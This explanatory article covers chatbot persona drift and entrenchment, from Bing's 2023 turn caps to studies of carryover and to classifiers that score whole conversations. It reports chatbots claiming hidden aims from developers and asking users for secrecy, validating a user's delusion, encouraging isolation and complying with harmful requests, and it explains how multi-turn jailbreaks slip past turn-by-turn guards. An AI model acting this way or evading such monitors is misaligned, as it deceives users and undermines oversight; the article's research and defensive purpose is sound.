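# Detecting and countering persona entrenchment during a conversation

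## What a chatbot's persona is and why conversation limits were introduced

A chatbot built on a large language model normally responds in the character of a helpful, honest assistant, called its default assistant persona. In some conversations the model moves away from this persona, and occasionally it settles into a different one, such as a mystical voice, an exclusive companion or an AI that claims to have hidden goals. Persona drift is any measurable movement away from the persona the model started with. Persona entrenchment is the narrower case in which the conversation itself makes the new persona harder to leave.

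The first widely known defence was a turn cap, which limits how many turns a conversation can have before the user must start again. A turn is one user message and the model's reply. Microsoft put a turn cap on its Bing chatbot in February 2023. Caps are easy to implement and understand, but they are poorly suited to this problem because of how a language model produces its replies.

### How a text predictor comes to play an assistant

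A language model is a program that computes what is likely to come next in a text. It works in tokens, which are small chunks of text such as a word, part of a word, a single character or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb for English of four characters, or three-quarters of a word, per token. The model produces one token, adds it to the text, and repeats this with the longer text until the reply is complete.

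Developers train such a model in stages. In the first, pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of writing. This writing includes novels, forum arguments and interview transcripts, so the model has to predict what many kinds of speaker would write next. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) trace a model's ability to play different characters to this stage in *The Assistant Axis*. The later stages, called post-training, teach the model to play one character, the AI assistant. Developers may fine-tune the model on curated conversations, reward the kinds of reply human raters prefer, or train it to follow a written specification of how the assistant should behave.

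Post-training leaves the other characters available. Lu and colleagues wrote instructions for 275 roles, among them gamer, oracle and hive, and gave them to three models whose weights anyone can download (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). They used the in-character replies to chart how the roles differ, and concluded that post-training moves a model towards the assistant's region of this space of characters but "only loosely tethers" it there. These models are modest by the standards of late 2026. Today's flagship products may well be held more firmly in that region, but they may still be able to leave it.

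### What the model reads before each reply

A chat model carries only text from one reply to the next. The context is all the text the model reads before it answers: the developer's instructions, the earlier messages from both sides, and anything else the software inserts, such as search results. According to *Context windows*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation for Claude, each turn's input consists of the whole previous conversation plus the new user message, and the reply becomes part of the next turn's input.

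A system prompt is the set of instructions that a developer or operator places at the start of the context. Users of consumer apps seldom see it. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the company's own apps begin every conversation with one to supply up-to-date information and encourage certain behaviour, such as discussing topics factually. *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the prompt Anthropic published for one model, opens with product information, including the name of the model the user has selected. Microsoft called the same thing a "metaprompt" in its responsible-AI document *The new Bing* (2023) and gave the example of an instruction to communicate in the language the user chooses.

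Current Claude models accept up to a million tokens of context, or about 750,000 English words by OpenAI's rule of thumb. The system prompt usually stays the same size while everything after it grows. If the system prompt is 1,000 tokens long and each turn adds 500, the system prompt makes up two-thirds of the text after one turn and about 3 per cent after 60. Its influence doesn't necessarily shrink at the same rate, since a model can give great weight to a short instruction. Anthropic also warns that accuracy and recall fall as the token count rises, an effect known as context rot, though this warning is about how well the model finds and uses information rather than about its character.

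The model's own replies are the important part of the accumulated text for its persona. Suppose a user gets the chatbot to give itself a secret name in the sixth turn. At the seventh turn, the context contains a transcript of an assistant with a secret name, and a plausible continuation keeps the name. The context still includes the system prompt, but it now also includes a reply from the assistant that contradicts it. Entrenchment is therefore possible in principle, but only experiments can determine how often it happens and how strong it is.

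Besides a model's text, researchers can observe its activations, the long lists of numbers its layers compute as it processes each token. They treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and have found that some character traits correspond to directions in that space. When a point lies further along one of these directions, the model shows the trait more strongly. Lu and colleagues found one such direction, the Assistant Axis, which runs from role-played characters towards the default assistant persona.

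### Microsoft's limits on Bing Chat

Microsoft opened a preview of its new Bing, a search engine with a chatbot, in February 2023. Microsoft set no limit on chat length at first, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day*. Strange exchanges soon became public. The best known involved Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist who wrote about the chatbot's split personality and, as GeekWire reported, could not sleep after the encounter.

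Microsoft had given its first explanation the night before that column appeared. It wrote in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that were unhelpful or out of line with "our designed tone". Microsoft gave two causes. Very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering. The model also tended to reflect the tone in which people addressed it, which could lead to a style Microsoft had not intended. The second cause is much closer to persona drift. Microsoft added that the unintended style took a lot of prompting to bring about and that most users would never see it.

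On 17 February, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* announced a cap of five turns per session and 50 per day. After the fifth turn, Bing prompted the user to start a new topic, and the user had to clear the context, in Microsoft's words, "so the model won't get confused". Five turns was a third of the length at which the company had reported trouble. The cap seemed likely to affect few users, since Microsoft's data showed that the vast majority found their answers within five turns and only about 1 per cent of chats ran to 50 or more messages.

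Users still disliked the cap. Four days later, in *The new Bing and Edge*, Microsoft described it as a response to "a handful of cases" and acknowledged that many people wanted longer chats back. It raised the limits to six turns per session and 60 per day, and announced a setting that would let users choose a more precise or a more creative tone. Microsoft soon added a counter under each reply to show users how close they were to the session limit.

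Microsoft kept raising the limits, and the session limit grew sixfold in under four months. Windows Central reported an increase from 10 to 15 turns per session, and the cap reached 20 in March. On 1 June the limits rose to 30 turns per session and 300 per day, as Microsoft's Jordi Ribas confirmed in a post that Neowin reproduced in *Microsoft Bing Chat expands to 300 daily turns and 30 in-session turns*.

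Part of the reason may have been a repair that had little to do with character. According to gHacks' *Microsoft increases Bing Chat turns to 200/20 per day*, the early system sometimes failed to distinguish its own answers from search results and the user's questions, and Microsoft added tags marking who had said what before it relaxed the limits. If that account is right, some of the odd behaviour in February came from a badly labelled transcript. Microsoft was also changing the product daily during these weeks, and none of its three February posts gives the rate of off-tone replies at different session lengths, before or after the cap. The episode therefore shows why a company introduced a turn cap, but not how well the cap worked against drift, let alone entrenchment.

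By April 2023, Microsoft's *The new Bing* had an entry headed "Limiting conversational drift", which attributes the turn limit to very long sessions that produced repetitive, unhelpful or off-tone replies. The entry was still there when Microsoft (2024) updated the document under the product's new name, Copilot in Bing. In September 2023, Mikhail Parakhin, a Microsoft executive, wrote that "nobody hits 30" and that the cap had become mostly a way to slow down bots and remind users to start a new conversation when the subject changed. OnMSFT's *Microsoft executive says nobody hits the conversation limit of 30* (2023) quotes the post, in which Parakhin also considered detecting subject changes automatically. That would have required an extra model call and slowed the product, as would any defence that inspects a conversation before every reply.

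### Caps and their substitutes in 2025 and 2026

Some products still limit the length of conversations, mainly in schools. MagicSchool, which supplies AI tools to teachers and pupils, announced in *Student Safety Updates* that student chats would close after about 50 messages. Its reasons included preventing "context drift" that might lower educational quality and complying with coming rules such as California's SB-243. A student who reaches the limit can open a new chat immediately. Edcafe AI's *Chatbot Message Limit* (2026) describes a similar feature that lets teachers choose how many messages a pupil may send, so that the chat fits the planned activity.

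Some workplace products have limits too. In the Microsoft user forum thread *Sorry, this conversation has reached its limit. Let's start a new chat*, a contributor noted that Microsoft does not publish the limit for the Copilot it sells to organisations. The contributor gave an unofficial estimate of roughly 80 to 120 messages as the usual stopping point, and attributed the limit mostly to computing cost and answer quality. A user posting as JenWest replied in February 2026 that a warning a few turns earlier would at least leave time to write a summary for the next chat.

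The large consumer chatbots mostly let conversations run long. The transparency note that Microsoft (2026) issued in November for the consumer version of Copilot lists no turn limit among its safeguards, though Copilot may remind people to take a break after a long stretch of continuous conversation. OpenAI introduced such reminders for ChatGPT in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), with a "Keep chatting" button that dismisses them. These reminders are for the user's benefit and do not change the context. Anthropic tries to keep long chats going by using software to summarize earlier messages as a conversation nears the limit of the context window. The chat can then continue "indefinitely in most cases", according to *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*.

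Conversation length still matters. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. Its example was a chatbot that correctly points to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent but, many messages later, gives an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI did not publish rates for such failures, and it was describing safety behaviour rather than a change of character. OpenAI, which has hundreds of millions of users, chose not to address the problem by capping conversation length.

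### The two errors of a turn cap

A cap treats the number of turns as a stand-in for the state of the conversation. Two invented examples show where that goes wrong.

In the first conversation, a programmer spends 60 turns with a chatbot building a stock-keeping system for a small shop. They fix a database query, rename some functions, argue about a date format and write tests. The sixtieth reply is in the same plain, helpful voice as the third. In the second, a user asks a chatbot what it is like to be an AI, calls the answer evasive and asks it to drop the corporate mask. By the fifth turn, the model has given itself a new name. In the eighth, it writes that it has aims it hides from its developers and asks the user to keep this secret.

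No single turn limit works for both conversations, because the one that goes wrong is the shorter one. A 30-turn cap stops the programmer halfway and removes the database layout and every earlier decision from the context, but the other conversation ends before reaching it. A five-turn cap would interrupt that conversation only after the new name had appeared, and would split the programming work into twelve sessions.

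The examples are made up, but the contrast between them has some support. Lu and colleagues tracked models' activations along the Assistant Axis during conversations on several kinds of subject. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, coding conversations stayed close to the assistant persona throughout, while therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about the nature of AI drifted steadily away from it. The study used simulated users and the same three open-weight models, and it measured drift, which may not become entrenched. Still, the result suggests that a conversation's subject is a better indicator of risk than its turn count alone. Drift can also appear within the first few turns, before any limit that users would tolerate takes effect.

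The useful part of a conversation cap is the restart, which removes the text that was reinforcing the new persona. But the user can bring that text back by pasting the old transcript into the new chat.

### Where a defence can act

A defence that responds to the state of the conversation can work in three places. One is the visible dialogue, meaning the messages themselves. Microsoft's consumer Copilot already runs the user's prompt, the conversation history and the system message through classifiers, models that sort text into categories. These classifiers look for harmful or inappropriate content, which a chatbot whose character has changed may not produce. OpenAI has moved in a similar direction with *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), an update aimed at risk that emerges gradually over a conversation.

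A defence can also change the context before the next reply by repeating the system prompt, replacing old messages with a summary or removing them. A chatbot's operator can do this without access to the model's internals. Someone who does have that access can also use the model's activations to monitor how far it has moved from the assistant persona, and can alter those activations while it is writing.

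## What persona entrenchment means and whether it happens

When a chatbot changes character, an ordinary question or a polite correction may be enough to restore the assistant, in which case the operator needs only a well-timed reminder. But if each turn in the new character makes the next correction less effective, the operator has to step in early or remove text from the context. Experiments up to late 2026 give good evidence that a model's earlier replies influence its later ones. The evidence that a changed persona becomes harder to leave the longer it lasts is much weaker, mainly because hardly anyone has tested it directly.

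### Drift, erosion and entrenchment

Drift can go in any direction. Often an assigned persona fades towards the model's default behaviour, which is called persona erosion. For example, a model told to tutor by asking questions may end up giving answers. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) train models to simulate patients and students. They describe a simulated patient with depression who is "cured" and cheerful after a single turn, and note that training for helpfulness tends to push models towards being overly cheerful.

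Persona entrenchment is the degree to which a model resists returning to its usual persona after drifting from it. This is separate from how far the model drifted. A model can drift a long way and return at the first ordinary question, in which case nothing was entrenched, or it can drift only slightly, say by adopting a pet name for the user, and keep using the name through ten requests to stop.

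A user who keeps pushing is one of several other things that can produce the same transcript. If every message tells the chatbot to drop its mask, a model that reacted only to the latest message would still sound unlike itself from start to finish. Lu and colleagues describe a conversation in which a user pressed Qwen 3 32B about its consciousness. The model hedged at first, but after the user rejected the hedges, it ended up telling the user, whose family had become worried, that the user was "touching the edges of something real". The model's activations moved away from the assistant persona as the user's pressure increased, so we can't tell from the transcript how much the earlier conversation contributed.

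A model may also keep a persona simply because it is following an instruction. If a user writes "answer as a pirate until I tell you otherwise", the model answers as a pirate on the fortieth turn for the same reason as on the second, and the persona should disappear when the user cancels the instruction.

Persona entrenchment is hardest to distinguish from openly played fiction. A model can write a scheming AI's lines for thirty turns and then, when the user asks for a pasta recipe, give one in its usual voice. Until someone steps outside the story, its text may be identical to that of a model that has started presenting the scheming AI as itself.

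### Holding the next message fixed

A test for entrenchment has to hold the next message fixed and vary only the history. Suppose a chatbot has spent *k* turns as a mystical oracle. The experimenter sends the same message, such as "Please stop speaking as the oracle and help me plan this week's meals", many times from that history and measures R(*k*), the share of replies that return to the default assistant persona. If the persona becomes entrenched, R(*k*) should fall as *k* grows, perhaps from 95 per cent after two turns to 80 per cent after ten and 40 per cent after forty. If R(*k*) stays flat, extra turns in the persona have not made it harder to leave.

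The test needs at least two controls. The first is a set of neutral histories of the same length, because long contexts make models worse at many things. The second is to give every history the same instructions, because the persona may otherwise persist in a longer history only because it contains more instructions to stay in character. A stricter version keeps every user message and edits only the assistant's replies, which isolates the effect of the text the model wrote.

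If R is lower after some turns in the persona than after none, the history has carried over. Entrenchment in the full sense also requires that return get harder as the history grows. Many experiments have found carryover, but far fewer have tested for this increase in difficulty.

Each turn in a persona makes the next one more likely if the model's replies enter the context, later replies tend to stay consistent with that context, and users answer the new persona in kind, which adds more text of the same sort. The first condition holds by design in ordinary chat software, which feeds every reply back to the model, but the other two are empirical claims.

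### Do earlier replies shape later ones?

The cleanest theoretical account comes from Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They treat the model as if it were weighing two hypotheses about the conversation: that the speaker has a certain persona, or that it does not. Every exchange in the context counts as evidence. In the notation of probability theory,

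log odds of the persona = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio,

where the prior odds reflect how readily the model adopts the persona with no examples, and the likelihood ratio measures how much better the persona explains the exchanges so far.

If, to use invented numbers, the odds of the persona start at 1 to 1,000 and double with each in-character exchange, its probability is about 3 per cent after five exchanges, 50 per cent after ten and 97 per cent after fifteen. Someone checking the conversation at the fifth exchange would see almost nothing wrong. The same arithmetic suggests that the persona would take time to reverse, since after twenty exchanges it would take ten equally strong contrary ones to get back to even odds.

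Bigelow and colleagues tested the rising half of this curve. They filled the context with up to 128 question-and-answer pairs in which the assistant agreed or disagreed with statements as a psychopath, a narcissist or a moral nihilist would. They then asked a new question from the same set. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probability of the persona's answer followed the predicted S-curve, and the fitted formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with held-out results. Later examples counted for less than earlier ones, so in practice evidence builds up more slowly than in the doubling example.

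Nobody instructed the model to adopt these traits, so instruction-following can't explain the result. But the set-up is still far from a conversation. The researchers wrote the exchanges in advance, the answers were "Yes" or "No", and nobody tried to return the model to its original persona. The experiment supports the idea that a persona strengthens as matching text accumulates, but we can only infer that it is hard to reverse.

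Studies that use a model's own replies find smaller effects. *Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026) examines refusal, sycophancy (agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy) and false answers, none of which is a persona. On one set of harmful questions, three open-weight models refused 90 per cent of the time after refusing the previous question and about 33 per cent of the time after answering it. But the researchers had placed similar questions next to each other, so a run of refusals may just reflect a run of especially dangerous questions rather than persistence.

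They then held the question fixed and compared replies that followed each kind of earlier behaviour. This is close to the test described above, except that the history varies in kind, not length. On the same set of harmful questions, Llama 3.1 8B was 17 percentage points more likely to refuse when it had previously refused than when it had not. Across all six datasets, the difference ranged from about 3 points, for false answers, to about 20, for one form of sycophancy. Earlier behaviour therefore still carries over when the question is held fixed, but the raw figures probably overstate the effect.

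Simhi and colleagues also asked how far back the influence reaches. The most recent reply had the most influence, and replies two and three turns back added a small amount in the same direction. When they shuffled the questions so that consecutive ones had unrelated topics, most of the carryover disappeared. A persona that depends on a coherent conversation might therefore weaken when the subject changes.

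Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) found a steeper decline in *Pigeonholing*, where they placed a wrong answer in the assistant's earlier turns one to five times and then asked the same question again. Between one repeat and five, the performance of three small models fell almost steadily, by a further 14 per cent or more. In a separate experiment on controversial claims, models abandoned their usual position to agree with something the assistant had apparently said earlier. A stance is closer to character than a mathematical error is, but it is only one part of a persona.

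Many of a chatbot's earlier replies don't affect how well it performs later. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed finished conversations with the same user messages but replaced the assistant's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged". Across five models, including recent ones such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, task scores rose by only 0.027 on average on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone wrong. At least one replacement improved the outcome in 64 per cent of these conversations, but 58 per cent of all the replacements changed nothing. If personas behave like task performance, a few replies may cause most of the entrenchment. The reply in which a chatbot first names itself would be an obvious candidate.

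Style also appears to carry over. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, found that quirks of style pass from turn to turn along with reasoning errors and invented facts. There is thus good evidence that replies tend to stay consistent with earlier ones. The strength of this tendency varies with the behaviour, the model and how closely the topics are connected, and most of the evidence concerns narrower things than character.

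### Do users respond in kind?

The last premise concerns the user's messages. Lu and colleagues grouped the user messages that came before the largest departures from the assistant persona. These included demands that the model reflect on its own workings or describe its experience, emotional disclosures, and requests for a particular authorial voice. A chatbot that talks about its inner life plausibly prompts more of these demands and emotional disclosures. In one of their cases, Qwen promised a lonely user that it would always be there, while the user withdrew further from other people.

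Frontier models played the user in most of these conversations, including all of those behind the grouping. The user messages are therefore a language model's predictions of what a person would write next, which are weak evidence about people. A proper test of the premise would vary the chatbot's reply at random and measure how real users respond. This effect cannot occur in the replay studies, because they keep the user's messages the same. Chat logs from people who developed delusions while using chatbots could also provide evidence.

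Conversations between two models are a cruder test of whether partners imitate each other. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics and mapped each reply to a point in a space representing meaning and style. When a model debated a copy of itself, its conversations ended in a region characteristic of that model. These regions remained distinct when the two copies discussed the topic without assigned sides, and repeated runs ended in similar places. Ko and Geiping call the regions attractor-like, after the mathematical term for a state that a system tends to settle into.

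When two different models debated, their final replies were on average 24 per cent closer together than when each had talked to itself. Claude Haiku moved least towards its partners, and they picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation. GPT-4.1 nano moved most. So partners do respond in kind, at least when they are language models, though some do so much more than others.

Ko and Geiping also recall the best-known example of two copies of a model reinforcing each other's behaviour. In tests that Anthropic published in 2025, more than 90 per cent of conversations between two instances of Claude Opus 4 went from philosophical exploration to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols. Anthropic named this pattern the "spiritual bliss" attractor. One proposed explanation is that each copy responded to the other's warmth with slightly more of its own. A human user interrupts this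 escalation, because people get bored, disagree or ask for help with something else.

An attractor is a weaker finding than entrenchment. These experiments show where conversations end up, but not how hard it is to get a model out, because nobody interrupted the debates with the same ordinary request after five or fifteen turns. Without assigned sides, each model settled at its own level of support for the claims under debate rather than simply becoming more extreme, and in debates between different models, Gemini, GPT and Qwen tended to soften their positions.

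*Drift No More?* (2025) also found that models' divergence from the intended behaviour levelled off in text-rewriting tasks and simulated customer-service conversations. *ContextEcho* (2026) found that in long coding sessions some models drifted almost at once and one hardly drifted. A plateau is evidence against endless escalation, but a persona that has stopped changing can still be hard to leave.

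### The pull of the latest message and of the default persona

The main evidence against entrenchment comes from the same study that made persona drift easy to measure. Lu and colleagues took about 15,000 user messages from their simulated conversations and turned each into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They then fitted a regression to test how well the message alone predicted where the next reply would fall on the Assistant Axis.

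The latest user message predicted the model's position well, accounting for 53 to 77 per cent of the variation (R²), depending on the model. It accounted for only 10 per cent of the variation in the change from the previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends mostly on the latest user message and much less on its previous position.

This fits poorly with a simple theory of accumulation, in which each provocative message moves the model one step further from the assistant persona, whatever its starting point. If that were so, the message should predict the size of the step, but it barely does. The data fit better if the model's position is largely set anew at every turn, in which case it would return to the assistant persona as soon as the user wrote something ordinary.

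But the regression does not hold the message fixed while varying the history. Late in a drifting conversation, a user might thank the chatbot for finally being honest about its feelings. That message reflects the earlier conversation, so some of the effect attributed to the message may come from the history. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the user's message depends on the context. To separate the two effects, a regression would need to include both the message and the model's previous position as predictors.

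A second experiment in the same paper does keep the next message constant. Lu and colleagues combined 275 role prompts with 10 harmless questions to create 2,750 opening turns, then followed each with the same 440 harmful requests. The further the opening reply was from the assistant persona, the more often the model complied (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52). However, the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, and the demon was more dangerous. The role prompt also stayed in the context throughout, so a compliant model may just have been following it. The experiment used only one opening turn per conversation, so it can't show what happens after many.

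Their insider-trading case shows a model gradually moving back toward the assistant persona. The first message assigned Qwen 3 32B the role of an information broker who helps clients trade on secrets, and the model's activations moved far from the assistant persona. They moved further when the user asked about the broker's background, but moved back when the user asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby trader should research investments. After enough of these ordinary requests, the activations were within the model's normal range. The model had consistently complied with earlier harmful requests, but it refused the next one, for help obtaining a fake passport, in half of the reruns.

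Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that the default assistant is itself an attractor. It is a counterexample to the idea that a persona can only deepen. But the recovery took several helpful turns and was incomplete, which suggests that the earlier conversation still had some influence. The passport request was also new, so we can't tell how much of the 50 per cent was due to the intervening explanations without knowing how often the broker would have refused the request at the start.

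Over much longer conversations, models also tend to return to their default persona, at least when they are playing fictional characters. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, gave seven models the roles of eight characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000, and held dialogues of more than 100 turns. They cut each dialogue at ten evenly spaced points and appended the same test questions at each one. This is almost exactly the fixed-message design, with conversation length as the variable.

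The characters' knowledge, style and consistency declined during the conversations, and their scores on a personality questionnaire moved away from the character's and towards those of the same model with no character assigned. By the last turn, the word patterns that distinguished in-character answers from the model's ordinary ones had fallen by 41 per cent. The models also refused unsafe questions more often, approaching their ordinary rate. Gemma 3 27B, playing Lestat, treated a question about how to kill someone painfully as a matter of technique at the start of the conversation, but refused outright after 102 turns. Larger models stayed in character better but still drifted.

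After a hundred turns of role-play, these personas were weaker, even though the character description was still in the system prompt. They faded faster when users set ordinary tasks than when users interviewed the character about itself. The consistency premise may even help explain the fading. Once a few replies slip into the default voice, they become part of the context, and the accumulated text starts to support the assistant persona.

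*Persistent Personas?* is weaker evidence about a chatbot that has slid into claiming hidden goals, because its characters were openly fictional and assigned in advance, and no one asked the models to stop. Its result also doesn't hold in every setting. *ANIMASK* (2026) placed six models in simulated story worlds and found that those with an explicit character description stayed in character to the end, scoring between 87 and 96 out of 100, typically with no trend over time. Without the description, the models had only the scenes already played from which to infer their character, and they matched it less and less as the transcript grew.

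### Attempts to bring a model back

Very few experiments vary the length of a persona's history and then try to reverse its effect. The closest work began with an accident in February 2026, when a personal agent called Paul, running on Claude Opus 4.5, stopped answering as Paul and referred to Paul as someone else. This happened just after a series of "heartbeats", scheduled messages that prompt an agent to check whether anything needs doing. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, Fraile Navarro (2026) suspected an echo chamber in which repeated mechanical exchanges had gradually displaced the persona.

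To test this, Fraile Navarro ran sessions with 1, 3, 7 or 15 heartbeats, followed by the same human message. When the system prompt described Paul at every turn, none of 20 sessions failed. When the software supplied the description only at the start, as in the original incident, the agent showed some sign of failure in 7 of 10 sessions with 7 heartbeats and in all 10 sessions at each of the other counts, so 15 heartbeats were no worse than one.

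In the original incident, the agent had also denied that it could message its user on the chat service Discord, and the user had corrected it by saying that they were reading its messages there. Each session now received the same correction, which restored normal conversation in 13 of the 37 affected sessions. The sessions had histories of different lengths, but recovery did not depend on the number of heartbeats. Sounding normal was also a poor measure of recovery. When 18 apparently recovered agents were asked in a follow-up who was speaking, only one still answered as Paul.

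The null result is limited because one heartbeat already caused a failure in every session, leaving no room for the rate to rise. Paul's failure was also erosion, since the agent fell back to being Claude. The identity that resisted correction was therefore the one that training supports, and an invented persona may be easier to dislodge. Fraile Navarro did find another kind of carryover. After a rich human exchange with Paul, the persona persisted without its description in all 20 sessions. Conversation alone can therefore sustain an assigned persona for at least a turn, even in a fairly recent commercial model.

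One recovery experiment outside personas does find a slope. In *Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026), a simulated user insisted on a wrong answer to a factual question with growing force, then asked the model to ignore all that and answer from knowledge. The experiment measured how much more probability the wrong answer still had than in a clean conversation. Across 14 combinations of seven small open-weight models and two sets of questions, asking the model to reset, retracting the claim or adding a stronger system instruction restored clean behaviour in only two.

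For five combinations with large effects, Shnaidman removed the pressure in stages and kept the final reset request the same. With the full history, the wrong answer still had 0.46 extra probability after the request. This fell to 0.41 without the most forceful turn, to 0.28 without the medium and strong turns, and to almost zero without any pressure. Neutral conversations of the same length left no such extra probability. The same request was therefore less effective after more misleading history, as entrenchment predicts.

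The removed turns differed in force as well as number, so the slope does not reflect length alone. The history also included both the user's insistence and the model's own agreeing answers, and Shnaidman could not tell which had the larger effect. Most importantly, a model may keep giving a wrong answer about toads without having changed the persona it presents.

No one appears to have published the full test on the cases that worry developers most, such as a chatbot that has come to describe itself as an AI with hidden aims. The test would not be hard to build. Researchers could take conversations that had drifted in this way, cut them after 5, 20 and 60 turns, add the same correction to each, and compare the results with neutral conversations of equal length. They could then rewrite the assistant's replies in its default voice, leaving the user's messages unchanged, to see whether the persona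 had persisted because of its own earlier replies.

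## Classifiers that read the whole conversation

An operator who wants to react to the state of a conversation, and not just to its length, can have a second program read the dialogue and raise an alarm. Many chatbots already run guard models, which are language models that label text as safe or unsafe, but these usually judge one message or one turn at a time. A trajectory classifier scores the conversation so far as a sequence. If *u*₁ is the user's first message, *a*₁ the chatbot's reply to it, and so on, the score after turn *t* is

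S(*t*) = *g*(*u*₁, *a*₁, *u*₂, *a*₂, …, *u*ₜ, *a*ₜ),

where *g* is whatever rule or model turns those messages into a number. The operator acts when S(*t*) reaches a chosen limit. A system that has to decide before the chatbot answers leaves out the last reply. A guard that judges turns singly is the special case in which *g* ignores everything except *u*ₜ and *a*ₜ.

Researchers have built *g* in four main ways: as a running total of turn scores, as a guard model that receives the full transcript, as a network that encodes each turn and then the conversation, and as a reasoning step that the chatbot completes before replying. Nearly all the evidence about these designs concerns jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to give harmful help that it would normally refuse. The studies can show how well each design combines evidence across turns, but their detection rates don't apply to persona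 drift, because developers trained or programmed these systems to find harmful requests rather than changed personas.

### What a turn-by-turn check misses

Suppose a guard scores each reply from 0 to 10 for signs of an exclusive-companion persona and raises an alarm at 5. The chatbot says it enjoys these talks (2), then that it missed the user (3), and later that the user's friends don't understand them the way it does (4). If its replies stay at 4 for another thirty turns, the guard still raises no alarm.

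Classifiers that judge one exchange at a time also miss many jailbreaks spread over several turns. In *SpecGuard*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested four open-weight guard models on 10,075 harmful and harmless dialogues in Chinese and English. Each guard judged every exchange separately, and a conversation counted as caught if the guard flagged any exchange in it. The guards caught between 6 and 63 per cent of the harmful conversations, depending on the guard and the dataset.

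SpecGuard caught 91 to 98 per cent of attacks, with false alarms on 2.8 to 10.7 per cent of harmless conversations. It uses text-matching rules to look for 15 kinds of fact, such as whether the user has set a harmful aim or the reply contains procedural detail. Ten further rules forbid certain combinations of these facts, four within a single turn and six from one turn to the next. Every alarm lists the rule and the turns that triggered it, so a reviewer can easily check it. But the gap between SpecGuard and the guards overstates the value of memory, because SpecGuard's developers consulted known attacks and sample dialogues when they wrote the rules.

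How much a turn-by-turn check misses depends on the kind of conversation. In *Cognitive Firewall*, Guida, Shikhhamzayev and colleagues (2026) tested the guard model Llama Guard 3 turn by turn. It stopped 96 per cent of direct harmful requests and 86 per cent of conversations that escalated gradually, but only one conversation in 50 when users had split a harmful aim into separate innocent-looking questions. Persona drift could be clear from a single reply, as when a chatbot announces hidden aims, but it may not be when the chatbot slowly becomes possessive.

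Checking only the user's messages can make a worsening conversation look as if it is improving. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) had three open-weight models talk to a persistent simulated user with one of two harmful aims. At the first reply, 85 to 100 per cent of the models' answers were safe. By the 101st message, about 50 turns in, the share had fallen to between 15 and 44 per cent. Meanwhile, the classifier that scored both sides generally rated the user's messages as increasingly safe. Salmani and Lewis caution that a message can look safe and still pursue the original aim through indirect wording, so the classifier may have rated the user's messages as safer than they were.

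### Running totals

The cheapest way to add memory to a turn-by-turn guard is to keep a running total of its scores. Each turn, the system shrinks the old total by a fixed factor, called the decay, and adds the new score:

C(*t*) = decay × C(*t* − 1) + *r*(*t*).

With a decay of 0.8, a limit of 6, and three turns that each score 3, the total is 3 after the first turn, 0.8 × 3 + 3 = 5.4 after the second, and 0.8 × 5.4 + 3 = 7.32 after the third. The third turn triggers the alarm, although each turn scores only half the limit.

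The decay makes earlier scores count for less over time. If the next turn scores 0, the total drops to 5.86, back under the limit. The decay also determines how low a steady score can be and still set off the alarm. A constant score *r* moves the total towards *r* ÷ (1 − decay), which here is five times *r*, so any steady score above 1.2 will eventually push the total over the limit. This helps catch slow drift, but it also means that a harmless conversation that stays mildly odd for long enough will set off the alarm.

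Tan, Igarashi and Echizen (2026), in *HRGuard*, use a rule of this kind to stop people from enlisting a chatbot to manipulate someone else, for example a person they are dating online. A judge model labels each turn, and the labels carry weights: 5 for grooming someone for money, 3 for isolating them from friends, 2 for emotional manipulation, −1 for protective advice and −4 for a safe refusal. Their sum is the turn score *r*(*t*), and the running total is

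C(*t*) = max(0, 0.85 × C(*t* − 1) + *r*(*t*)).

HRGuard sends a fixed refusal and stops the conversation if the turn score reaches 5, if the total reaches 6, or if the judge finds one of several severe labels or combinations.

Tan and colleagues tested HRGuard on 1,000 scripted five-turn conversations with each of eight chatbots. In half, the user wanted to manipulate someone, and in the other half the user feared being manipulated. Without a defence, the chatbots gave harmful help in 78.9 per cent of the manipulators' conversations. A general safety instruction in the system prompt lowered this only to 52.9 per cent. The rate fell to 13.0 per cent when HRGuard checked the user's messages before each reply, and to 10.1 per cent when it checked the replies afterwards. Each check failed almost completely on one chatbot, but with both in place the judge found no harmful help in 4,000 manipulators'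 conversations.

These results are weak evidence about the running total itself. When Tan and colleagues used only the turn limit or only the cumulative limit, the gate triggered about as often, usually around the second turn, before much of a total could accumulate. Five turns are also too few to show the drawback of accumulating scores. If a frightened user's every turn earns a 2 for emotional manipulation and a −1 for the chatbot's protective advice, the total is only 3.7 after five turns but passes 6 on the fifteenth.

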